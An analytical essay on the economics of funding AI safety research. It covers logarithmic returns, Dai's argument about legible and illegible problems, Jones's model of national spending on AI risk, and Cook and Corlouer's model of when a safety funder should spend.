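With logarithmic returns, the marginal value of research spending depends on the field's cumulative spending, so doubling the annual budget doesn't immediately halve it. If a field has spent $1 billion and spends another $200 million this year, its total reaches $1.2 billion. If it spends $400 million instead, the total reaches $1.4 billion, and the marginal value is only 14% lower than at $1.2 billion. This assumes that past research remains useful and that the field can find enough people for the larger budget, neither of which is certain.

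Cotton-Barratt thought that tractability usually matters less than scale or neglectedness because difficulty enters through a logarithm. In the example above, if the field needed $10 trillion instead of $100 billion for an even chance of success, k would only halve. He made exceptions for problems that are impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and for problems so hard that no plausible amount of work will solve them soon, like sending people to other stars. People who think current AI safety budgets are far below a threshold are claiming that AI safety is a problem of the second kind. The formula isn't evidence against their view, because it assumes that an early solution is possible.

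### How good the evidence is

The simplest test of the law uses fields whose resources grow exponentially. If returns are logarithmic, a constant percentage increase in total resources adds the same amount of progress each year, so progress is linear in time. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while scientific resources grew exponentially, and inferred logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt's own model led him to the same prediction before he knew of Rescher's work.

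He also cites drug approvals in the United States, where new drugs have accumulated roughly linearly even though the resources spent on developing them grew exponentially. But he notes that this may not be entirely because researchers found the easy drugs first. Stricter regulation or worse choices by companies could produce the same pattern.

He illustrates how to use such a trend with an example from medical research. If total resources grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in resources is associated with 0.6 months of healthy life. At that rate, doubling the resources would add about 14 months, and a tenfold rise would add just under four years. He chose the numbers for illustration and attributed the entire improvement to research.

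Experience curves provide less direct support. Each doubling of a factory's total output of a product tends to reduce the unit cost by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt derives this pattern by assuming that learning effort grows with production, that returns to that effort are logarithmic, and that separate breakthroughs reduce costs multiplicatively. If each doubling brings one breakthrough that cuts costs by 20%, a $100 product falls to $80 and then to $64. The evidence supports the three assumptions together, so it can't confirm logarithmic returns separately. He also notes that quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption, but this has little bearing on research.

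The most relevant evidence for a young field comes from Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors. He found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones. Returns still diminish under a square-root relationship, but more slowly, and quadrupling the number of contributors doubles the number of first-rate ones. Cotton-Barratt questioned how well such counts measure progress. If historians and prize committees recognise only so many people as first-rate at a time, that limit may itself produce diminishing returns.

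Square-root returns also take a long time to distinguish from logarithmic ones. If resources grow by 3% a year, annual output stays constant under logarithmic returns and rises by only 56% in 30 years under square-root returns. A change in what counts as a discovery could easily hide that rise.

More recent data on research productivity also point to diminishing returns. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated that research effort across the United States has to double about every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

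The chip figures fit Cotton-Barratt's law if progress means the number of times density has doubled. Research effort rose 18-fold over about four decades, so it doubled roughly once a decade, while chip density doubled about five times a decade. The number of density doublings therefore grew linearly while effort grew exponentially. But if progress means the number of transistors on a chip, returns increased steeply, because each doubling of effort multiplied that number by about 30. Whether the data show diminishing or increasing returns therefore depends on which measure of output is closer to what people value.

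### What transfers to AI safety

In AI safety, results are valuable because they raise the chance of success. If each doubling of research effort adds a fixed number of percentage points to that chance, returns are logarithmic. If each doubling multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor greater than 2, returns increase at first. We cannot learn which is closer to the truth from evidence about drugs and chips, even if the rate of discovery in safety research follows Cotton-Barratt's law exactly.

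The assumption that no single discovery dominates is also questionable. It is reasonable if safety comes from many measures that each remove part of the risk, such as tests for dangerous abilities, better monitoring and stronger security. But if safety depends on one insight into how to give AI systems the right goals, progress will come in a single jump at an unknown time. Cotton-Barratt recommends his single-problem model for such cases. In that model, returns are logarithmic only when averaged over the problem's possible difficulties.

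Logarithmic returns are a sensible assumption when people know little about a problem's structure, but they should abandon it when they know more. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have vaccinated the world, since distribution to billions of people costs far more than that, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. People rarely know the cost of a solution this well in AI safety, so the logarithm is a better guide there than it was for vaccines.

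Models of AI safety often assume diminishing returns. For example, a research proposal published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, described a planned model for estimating the marginal value of different kinds of safety work. The model was to include uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive, and diminishing returns to each type of work. Recommendations from such a model can't be evidence that returns diminish, because the model assumes it. The proposal also suggested that building the field's capacity matters more if human-level AI is far away, because people then have time to benefit from it.

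### The first dollars in a young field

Fixed costs are one reason for returns to increase early on. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to early-stage researchers and people moving into work on existential risk, estimated in 2024 that it needed well over $1 million a year to do its job properly. At about $100,000 per person-year, $1 million would pay for about ten person-years. Divided equally, that might support five to ten people in training or changing careers and two to five full-time independent researchers. With much less, the fund could hardly have maintained both a path into the field and a group of researchers independent of AI companies.

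This is a good reason not to fund such an organisation at a tenth of its planned size. It applies much less to the entire field, because $1 million is small next to a total budget of hundreds of millions.

Infrastructure that many organisations share, such as training programmes and experienced managers, could have a larger effect. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) announced a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund that will support early-stage work to build the field's "absorptive capacity", its ability to use more money well. The plan assumes that much more philanthropic money will soon arrive and that there are too few organisations to receive it. If both assumptions are right, these grants will make later ones more valuable.

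A simple extension of the law adds a set-up cost. Suppose a field produces nothing until it has spent F, and total benefit after that grows with ln(x/F), where x is total spending. Marginal value is highest just after F and then falls, but the average benefit per dollar keeps rising until x is about 2.7 times F, or about $270 million if the set-up cost is $100 million. Someone deciding whether to start the field should plan for a budget of about that size, but someone adding money to an established field should expect diminishing returns.

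Returns may also increase early on because the field has not agreed on a method. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) argued that the case for putting existential risk first may depend on giving weight to future generations. In the discussion, a writer for 80,000 Hours guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk is very cost-effective, and that returns would be 10 to 100 times lower once the world had spent tens or hundreds of billions. Lifland found this plausible but not obvious. He described AI safety as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet share basic concepts and methods, so there may be no easy wins to take first. He also thought it unclear whether past work, other than building the field, had done more good than harm.

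One participant, replying to Lifland, accepted his point about the field's immaturity but still guessed that returns were logarithmic "the whole way down", with perhaps "a bit of increasing returns" within the first $100 million or the first 100 people. Another participant, who had helped estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, said those estimates had also assumed logarithmic returns, but only for roughly the first $3 billion.

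The participants in this exchange therefore disagreed about returns over a short initial stretch. The two limits are not equivalent, since $100 million would employ 100 people for ten years at $100,000 per person-year. Dearnaley's lower estimate of past AI safety work was 3,600 person-years, more than three times that amount. The exchange gives little reason to expect increasing returns now, and it contains guesses and modelling assumptions rather than measurements. If returns are logarithmic from $100 million to $3 billion, the last dollar in that range is worth one-thirtieth as much as the first.

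The 80,000 Hours writer's cost illustration follows almost the same curve. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, and a second point might cost more than $100 billion. If the world had already spent about $1 billion, each point would require a roughly tenfold increase in total spending.

Lifland's point could still matter at larger budgets. In the example with 100 problems, researchers who could not identify the easy ones solved almost nothing at first. A field without a shared method may stay in that position for a long time, however many people it employs. A conceptual advance could then reveal tractable problems that nobody has spent anything on, and the marginal value of spending would jump. Funders would see increasing returns from the work that led to the advance and diminishing returns after it. Such an advance depends on insight as well as money,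 so spending more may not bring it much closer.

### When more safety research does harm

A logarithm always increases, so this model assumes that more research never makes the future worse. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, argues that some safety research may do so. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system while it appears unsolved, and illegible if they are likely to overlook it. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay release, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

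An invented example shows how this changes the return curve. Suppose success is worth 100 points and catastrophe is worth zero. An AI system has a visible flaw with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and a hidden flaw with an independent 30% chance of causing one. Cautious leaders wait until the visible risk falls to 20%. Waiting is worth 70 points because researchers may find the hidden flaw in the meantime. Reckless leaders release the system immediately, whatever the visible risk.

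| Visible risk after safety research | Value with cautious leaders | Value with reckless leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 35 |
| 30% | 70 | 49 |
| 20% | 56 | 56 |
| 10% | 63 | 63 |
| 0% | 70 | 70 |

With cautious leaders, research lowers expected value by 14 points when it makes the system look safe enough to release. Further research on the visible flaw can at most bring it back to 70. With reckless leaders, the same research raises expected value throughout. Reducing the visible risk from 50% to 20% is worthwhile if the chance that the leaders are reckless is more than 40%. Competition between companies makes recklessness more likely, since a company that waits may lose its lead.

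Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible can be almost as good as solving it. In the example, cautious leaders who understood both flaws would wait until the combined risk was 20%, and the release would be worth 80 points instead of 56. He adds that once a problem is legible, direct work on it can quickly go from helpful to harmful if other illegible problems remain. Organisations that hired staff and built a reputation around the problem may find it hard to stop.

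One commenter distrusted any argument that a straightforward improvement is bad because other people will respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same structure, since a more capable system also does harm only if people release it too early or fail to secure it. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. The commenter was more worried that work on legible problems makes illegible ones worse. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems to give answers that people rate highly.

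Dai also anticipated the objection, which he attributed to Christiano, that work on a legible problem can be a prerequisite for solving a less legible one. For example, researchers may learn from aligning current systems how to align much more capable ones. Dai would ask how strong that dependence is, and whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. His argument is also weaker if partial safety reduces the harm done by systems that companies release anyway, because any improvement then has some value.

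The argument is strongest for safety research that makes a product easier to sell. Companies have strong reasons to fund that work themselves, so a donor's contribution may add little to the total and mainly bring the release forward. Dai expects researchers and funders to neglect illegible problems for the same reason that leaders overlook them. If so, a field that grows quickly may put most of its new money into legible problems. The marginal value of funding could then fall faster than logarithmic returns imply, or even become negative, while good uses for the money remain.

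## Jones's model of national spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that each dollar spent on reducing AI risk achieves less than the one before, but still concluded that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $300 billion.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, started from the value that US agencies put on preventing one death when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. He compared this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Neither comparison accounts for how much AI risk each dollar would remove, so he built a model that does.

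### The risk function

In the model, people have an income y and divide it between consumption and x, the amount they spend on reducing AI risk. A single danger of extinction arrives at the end of a period lasting T years. If people survive, they go back to consuming their whole income. They choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where u is the benefit they get from consumption, V is the value of their lives after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The chance of extinction is

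δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αNx).

The parameters have the following meanings:

- δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything.
- φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. The rest, (1 − φ)δ0, remains however much people spend.
- N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending.
- α is the effectiveness of spending, which determines how quickly the removable risk falls.

Few people have intuitions about α, so Jones set it by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. His baseline was one half. He also assumed an initial risk of 1%, half of it removable.

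| Total spent | Risk of extinction | Removed by the latest year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | |
| One year's GDP | 0.75% | 0.25 points |
| Two years' GDP | 0.625% | 0.125 points |
| Three years' GDP | 0.5625% | 0.0625 points |

Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, spending a second removes another quarter, and spending a third removes another eighth. The chance of survival rises with x at the rate φδ0 × αN × e^(−αNx), which is highest when x is zero. Returns therefore diminish from the first dollar, whatever values the parameters take. Jones assumed this shape and did not derive it from evidence about safety research.

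Jones's function also describes a spending threshold whose level is unknown, if people think the threshold is most likely to be at the first dollars spent, with the likelihood halving for each additional year's GDP spent. Someone who expects the threshold to be far above current spending would use a different curve.

### Calibration and results

The baseline period is ten years. Jones valued the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. After ten years that person has 30 years left instead of 40, so he reduced the value by a quarter. Discounting at about 1% a year then brings it to about 122 years of consumption. He also assumed that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, so the welfare lost per dollar of spending rises as the budget grows.

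The table gives the best level of spending in the baseline and in several variations on it.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
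| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future generations count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better technology for reducing risk doesn't always justify more spending. The best budget rises from 7.2% to 15.8% of GDP when the share of removable risk that a year's GDP could eliminate rises from a fifth to half, but it falls to 12.5% when that share reaches 80%. By then most of the removable risk is gone, so further spending would reduce it only slightly.

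Every row but the last includes only people alive today. For the last row, Jones added future people equal in number to the present population, and valued each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American. Some philosophers consider trillions of future people, but even this much smaller number nearly doubles the best budget.

Jones's main results of 15.8%, 8.3% and 29.5% are the same in the January 2025 draft and the March version. In the abstracts of the working paper and the published chapter, he makes the more cautious claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered, even if future generations are given no weight.

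### A decade of spending for the price of a year

These optimal budgets are hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, removes 0.25 percentage points of risk. That is $34 million for each life saved on average, more than three times the value Jones assigns to a life. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, save lives at about $25 million each. Under these assumptions a country should spend nothing, yet the model's optimal budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

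The cause appears to be a mismatch in units of time. In the risk function, people spend x in each of the T years, but the cost side of the calculation counts only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget then falls to zero in every row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to about 5%.

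Jones's percentages still apply if the risk is ten times as high as he assumed. With the full decade of costs included, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP for someone who puts the risk at 10%, and 8.3% for someone who puts it at 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. However, those estimates are not forecasts for the next ten years, and Jones himself chose 1%. With his other baseline values, no spending is worthwhile unless the risk is above about 2.4%.

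The correction has less effect on a simpler calculation in the same paper. At the best budget, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the risk, times the value of life in years of consumption, times the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones guessed that this last figure is at least 0.01. With a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, 0.01 gives a ratio of 1.8%. Spread over ten years, this is 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion. The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated that worldwide spending on existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024, as reported in DT Next's *Future-proofing*. The case for spending far more now depends on Jones's guess, but it is still strong if the guess is about right.

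### Spending too little and having increasing returns

Jones claims that society spends too little on AI safety, meaning that the next dollar would do more good in safety work than in consumption. This does not imply increasing returns, which would require each additional dollar spent on safety to do more good than the one before.

In Jones's function, with a 10% risk and the full decade of costs, the first dollar spent brings benefits worth about $4.20. Once the country has spent a year's GDP over the decade, the next dollar brings about $2.10, and giving it up costs people the equivalent of about $1.20 because they have less left to consume. The country is therefore still spending too little at that point, even though the marginal value of spending has halved.

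Carl Shulman, who doubted that altruistic spending has increasing returns, also thinks governments spend too little. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, he and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risk, without giving special weight to the far future. The two views are consistent because, when returns diminish, an extra dollar does more good in a country that has spent little so far.

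On Jones's assumptions, the first billion dollars reduces risk by more than any later billion, and it does so even if nobody spends more. A donor's few million dollars therefore make a difference even if governments never raise spending to his figure of 1% of GDP, or $300 billion. Someone who thinks spending must reach a threshold before it helps can also think that society spends far too little, but on that view the next million may well not reduce risk at all.

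### Replacing the exponential with a threshold

If a known threshold replaces the exponential, the only sensible budgets are zero and the exact amount needed to remove all of the removable risk. Any amount in between reduces consumption without reducing risk.

If the risk is 1% and spending can remove half of it, removing that half is worth 0.005 × 122, or about 0.61 years of consumption per person. Spending a share s of income each year for ten years costs 10 × s/(1 − s) years of consumption, given how Jones values lost consumption. The benefit exceeds the cost if s is below about 5.8%, so a programme that needs 5% of GDP a year is worth funding in full, but one that needs 6% should get nothing. If we count only one year of spending, as Jones does, the cutoff is about 38%.

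The next table compares three curves with the same midpoint. In each, spending 3% of GDP a year for ten years either removes half of the removable risk or raises the chance of having removed it all to one half. The exponential is therefore more optimistic than Jones's baseline, which needs 10% a year to do the same. The known threshold is exactly 3%. In the last column, the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 3%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The figures are net gains over spending nothing, as a percentage of one year's consumption.

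| Spending each year | Exponential | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | +2.5 | −10.1 | −8.8 |
| 2% | +2.2 | −20.4 | −10.8 |
| 3% | −0.4 | +30.1 | −0.5 |
| 4% | −4.8 | +19.4 | +9.6 |
| 5% | −10.8 | +8.4 | +6.9 |
| 6% | −18.0 | −2.8 | −2.9 |

With the exponential, the best budget is about 1.4% of GDP a year, and a government could find it by starting small and adding money until further increases brought no net gain. That approach fails with either threshold, because spending 1% or 2% is worse than spending nothing. A government that tried a small programme and measured the results would probably cancel it, even though spending 4% a year would have been worthwhile in both cases.

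As the cost of the work rises above its level in the table, the best budget under the exponential curve shrinks gradually to zero. Under a known threshold, the best budget rises in step with the cost until it reaches 5.8% of GDP, then drops to zero. In the threshold case, an analyst who slightly underestimated the cost could recommend a huge programme when the best budget was zero.

### The effectiveness of spending

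Everything so far depends on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about the paper, asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The commenter noted that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse, and feared that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. In Jones's function, more spending always lowers the risk, so the model excludes this possibility.

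In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, observed that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, but that it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so people would lose some of AI's benefits or receive them later. A budget for safety research alone leaves out the value of those lost or delayed benefits.

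Jones accounted for uncertainty by running 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, treating every value within a range as equally likely. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%. The value of life ranged from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. He then repeated the exercise with future generations included, and again with initial risks of up to 10%.

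| Result of the simulations | Main case | Future generations count | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best budget, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Best budget is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Best budget is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The best safety budget is zero in a third of the main simulations, so Jones allowed for the possibility that safety spending is a waste. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give an exact figure for the best budget but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

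The ranges are a weaker reply than they seem, because drawing effectiveness evenly from 0% to 99% gives only about a 10% chance that spending a year's GDP would remove less than a tenth of the removable risk. A sceptic about safety research might put that chance at 90%. The simulations also share the mismatch in time units, so their averages are too high. Nor is the average of the best budgets itself the best budget, because each simulation calculates what people should spend if they know how effective the money is, but a real government has to choose one amount before it knows.

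The simulations also do not test whether returns increase. They all use the same exponential form, so varying the parameters can change how much a country should spend but cannot produce a case in which a small budget is useless and a large one is worthwhile.

### Whether a country would pay

Jones treats the country as one person who pays the whole cost and receives the whole benefit. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compared Jones's recommendations with what governments spend on asteroids, another danger that one country's efforts reduce for everyone. She estimated the US cost of asteroid defence generously, at $3 billion, and guessed that this spending had halved the risk of a devastating impact. If returns are constant, the implied value of an American life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she took from Jones. Europe spends about half as much per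 person, and other countries spend almost nothing.

Chevalier thinks people either care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths would suggest or find small probabilities hard to judge. She also expects free-riding to be worse for AI, because a country that slows its own AI development gives up immediate profits, and rivals may respond by taking more risk. Diminishing returns add to this problem because, in Jones's risk function, every dollar one country spends lowers the value of the next dollar for all the others, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

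## Cook and Corlouer's model of a safety funder

Jones asked how much a country should spend on AI risk, while Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled when a foundation should spend money it has already set aside. They built the model, described in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing great suffering. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The model combines diminishing returns to spending with an S-curve for the chance of success, so its results show which has more effect.

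In the model, one funder controls all the money that donors have committed to AI safety, which removes the free-riding that worried Chevalier. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Cook and Corlouer let users define success, for example as avoiding an existential catastrophe or as AGI that shares human values.

### From spending to the chance of success

Each year the funder spends money on research and influence, and the rest earns a return. Research covers technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. It represents how well people could make AGI safe if they had complete control over it. Influence is how much control they actually have over its development, through personal connections or laws.

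The stock of research R changes each year by

x^0.3 − 0.03 × R,

where x is that year's spending on research in millions of dollars. Doubling the year's spending produces 23% more new research. The second term means that 3% of the stock becomes obsolete each year. Influence follows a similar rule with an exponent of 0.2, so doubling the spending buys 15% more. It also fades much faster, losing half its value in about 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for the attention of AI companies. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that the figure would eventually fall to 2%. On the other hand, existing influence makes new influence cheaper, because people who already have a good reputation find it easier to win trust.

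These exponents apply to each year's spending, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's law returns diminish with the total spent on a field so far. Having more years to spend the money therefore matters a lot in this model. If we ignore obsolescence, $100 million buys five times as much research when spread evenly over ten years as when spent in one.

Research and influence together determine *preparedness*, S, and the chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment is a logistic function of preparedness:

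Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

Here S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l is the steepness of the curve. The technical appendix omits the reciprocal and gives the formula as 1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)), which is always above 1 and falls as preparedness rises. This is probably a typographical error, because the simplified version of the model in the same work has the correct formula and the published results are all below 1.

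Finally, the funder averages Q over the possible arrival dates of AGI and discounts it by 2% a year, to allow for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer call the result utility. A success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022, so utility would be below 1 even if success were certain.

### How far research can replace influence

A safety technique is of little use if the company that builds AGI ignores it, and access to that company is of little use to people with no technique to offer. The formula for preparedness therefore lets users choose how easily one stock can replace the other:

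S = (0.6 × R^ρ + 0.4 × I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

I is influence, and ρ measures how easily one stock can substitute for the other. At ρ = 1, they are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls, preparedness depends more on whichever stock is scarcer. Cook and Corlouer chose ρ = 0.3 because they thought the problem was mainly technical but impossible to solve in practice without influencing AI developers.

Suppose the stocks of research and influence are both 100, so preparedness is 100. Doubling research alone raises preparedness to 160 if the two are perfect substitutes, 154 if ρ is 0.3 and 110 if ρ is −10. When research is 100 and influence is zero, preparedness is 60 if they are perfect substitutes, 18 if ρ is 0.3 and zero if ρ is zero or lower.

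How the funder should divide the money depends heavily on how well research and influence can substitute for each other. In the standard case, each receives about half. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, which is cheaper and lasts longer. If they are very poor substitutes, the funder has to buy influence quickly, because the community starts with much more research than influence.

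Doubling both stocks only doubles preparedness, whatever the value of ρ, so poor substitutability doesn't produce increasing returns here, unlike Dai's product of several chances of success. Research grows roughly with the 0.3 power of the budget, and influence grows with about the 0.29 power once its effect on its own price is included. Preparedness therefore has strongly diminishing returns to money.

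### What a larger budget achieves

Cook and Corlouer calculated the funder's utility for eight starting budgets, using the best spending plan they could find for each. They took the actual budget to be $4 billion. The last column shows each increase in utility divided by the extra money.

| Starting money | Share of actual budget | Utility | Percentage points added per extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
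| $4 million | 0.1% | 0.031 | |
| $40 million | 1% | 0.044 | 3.6 |
| $400 million | 10% | 0.092 | 1.3 |
| $2 billion | 50% | 0.219 | 0.79 |
| $4 billion | 100% | 0.317 | 0.49 |
| $4.4 billion | 110% | 0.332 | 0.38 |
| $6 billion | 150% | 0.386 | 0.34 |
| $40 billion | 1,000% | 0.668 | 0.08 |

The gain per dollar falls at every step, and by the last row it is about a fortieth of its starting value. Value is therefore a concave function of money over the whole table, even though success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. A short convex stretch could still lie between two of the eight points, but a long one is unlikely.

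These figures show diminishing returns, even though a tenfold rise from $40 million adds 5 points and a tenfold rise from $4 billion adds 35. Each doubling costs twice as much as the one before but adds less than twice as many points. The gain per doubling is 0.4 points at the bottom of the table, about 10 between $2 billion and $4 billion, and about 12 between $4.4 billion and $6 billion. Up to $6 billion, returns diminish more slowly than they would if utility were logarithmic in spending. On a graph with money on a logarithmic scale, utility would follow an S-curve.

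Even a funder with almost no money has a utility of 0.031, because the community already has some research and influence, and the chance of success would be above zero even without them.

### When money would have increasing returns

The two curves in the model pull in opposite directions, and the general formula for combining them shows when the S-curve wins. Suppose the funder keeps the same plan but multiplies every year's spending, so that the research the money buys is R = a × m^η, where m is the budget, a is a constant and η is the exponent. Leave influence aside. The chance of success then has a second derivative with respect to money of

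l × Q(1 − Q) × (ηR/m²) × [η × l × R × (1 − 2Q) − (1 − η)].

Everything before the square brackets is positive, so returns increase only if

l × R × (1 − 2Q) > (1 − η)/η.

With η at 0.3, the right-hand side is 2.33. On the left, l × R is the amount the money has added to the log odds of success, and 1 − 2Q is less than 1. The money must therefore have multiplied the odds of success by more than e^2.33, or about 10, while the chance of success is still well below 50%. A problem that starts with a 10% chance of success cannot meet this condition, because multiplying its odds by ten brings the chance above 50%, where 1 − 2Q is negative.

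The same condition gives the highest starting chance at which any budget has increasing returns. The starting chance is the chance people would have when AGI arrives if the funder spent nothing more.

| Exponent η | (1 − η)/η | Returns can increase only if the starting chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5.67 | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.6% |
| 0.45 | 1.22 | 3.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

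Cook and Corlouer used η = 0.3 for research, tested 0.15 and 0.45, and gave 0.1 to 0.6 as their 90% confidence interval. Their three levels of difficulty start with a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. None of these chances is low enough for increasing returns unless η is well above their best guess. The table omits the steepness l because l affects only how much money the funder needs to reach a given point on the curve. Their work gives two values of l for the medium case, 0.10 and 0.15, but the difference doesn't affect the table.

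The table compares two problems, one that starts with a 10% chance of success and one that starts with a 0.1% chance. In both, a budget of m billion dollars adds 2 × m^0.3 to the log odds of success. Each figure in parentheses is the average gain in percentage points per extra billion dollars since the row above.

| Budget | Starting chance of 10% | Starting chance of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 45% (+35) | 0.73% (+0.63) |
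| $2 billion | 57% (+12) | 1.16% (+0.43) |
| $4 billion | 70% (+6.6) | 2.0% (+0.44) |
| $8 billion | 82% (+3.1) | 4.0% (+0.50) |
| $16 billion | 92% (+1.2) | 9.0% (+0.63) |
| $32 billion | 97% (+0.3) | 22% (+0.83) |

Returns on the harder problem diminish until the budget reaches $1.8 billion, increase until $41 billion, and diminish again after that. The increase is mild, with the gain per billion only about doubling as the budget goes from $2 billion to $32 billion. For returns to increase steeply, the starting chance would have to be far below 0.1%, or money would have to buy research much more efficiently than it does in this model.

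As with log odds, a low overall chance of success isn't enough to make value rise faster than spending if the chance is low because of uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Cook and Corlouer advise users to enter the chance of success only for worlds where safety work can make a difference, because adding worlds where AGI goes well or badly whatever anyone does doesn't change the best plan. If a funder is 95% sure that AGI will go badly regardless, and otherwise expects a 10% starting chance, the overall chance is 0.5%, but the return curve is the 10% column of the table divided by 20.

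### Why a poor funder saves

The S-curve has more effect on when the funder should spend. A funder with ten times the actual budget should spend at a much higher rate from the beginning, and one with a tenth of it should save. Cook and Corlouer explain that a rich funder can aim for the steep middle of the curve immediately, while a poor one saves to reach it later.

Preparedness is worth little while success remains unlikely. A funder with little money who spends it all at once buys some preparedness on the flat part of the curve, and much of its influence disappears within a few years. If the funder waits, the money grows. Cook and Corlouer assumed that safety funding was growing by 20% a year, partly because new donors were joining, and that growth would slow to 8.5%. At those rates, $400 million takes roughly 20 years to become $4 billion if the funder spends nothing. But the savings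 are worthless if AGI arrives first, so a funder who saves is betting that AGI will arrive late.

This is consistent with the diminishing returns in the earlier table, which compares funders who have different amounts of money and have each chosen the best time to spend it. A poor funder's extra dollar can be worth more than a rich funder's even if both would do better to wait ten years to spend it.

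Whether difficulty raises or lowers the best spending rate depends on when AGI is likely to arrive. The table gives the approximate share of capital that Cook and Corlouer recommended spending each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

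These rates are rough. Elsewhere the same work gives 6.5% and 9% for a hard problem with a 2050 median.

If AGI is likely to arrive soon, a funder facing a harder problem should spend faster, since there is no time to save and the money will probably have no use afterwards. If AGI is likely to arrive later, a funder facing a harder problem should save more. This is because an even chance of success on the hard problem takes about 12 times as much additional preparedness as on the easy one. At an exponent of 0.3, buying 12 times as much research over the same number of years costs about 3,500 times as much. No funder can afford that, but a funder with decades to work can let capital grow and then spread spending over many years.

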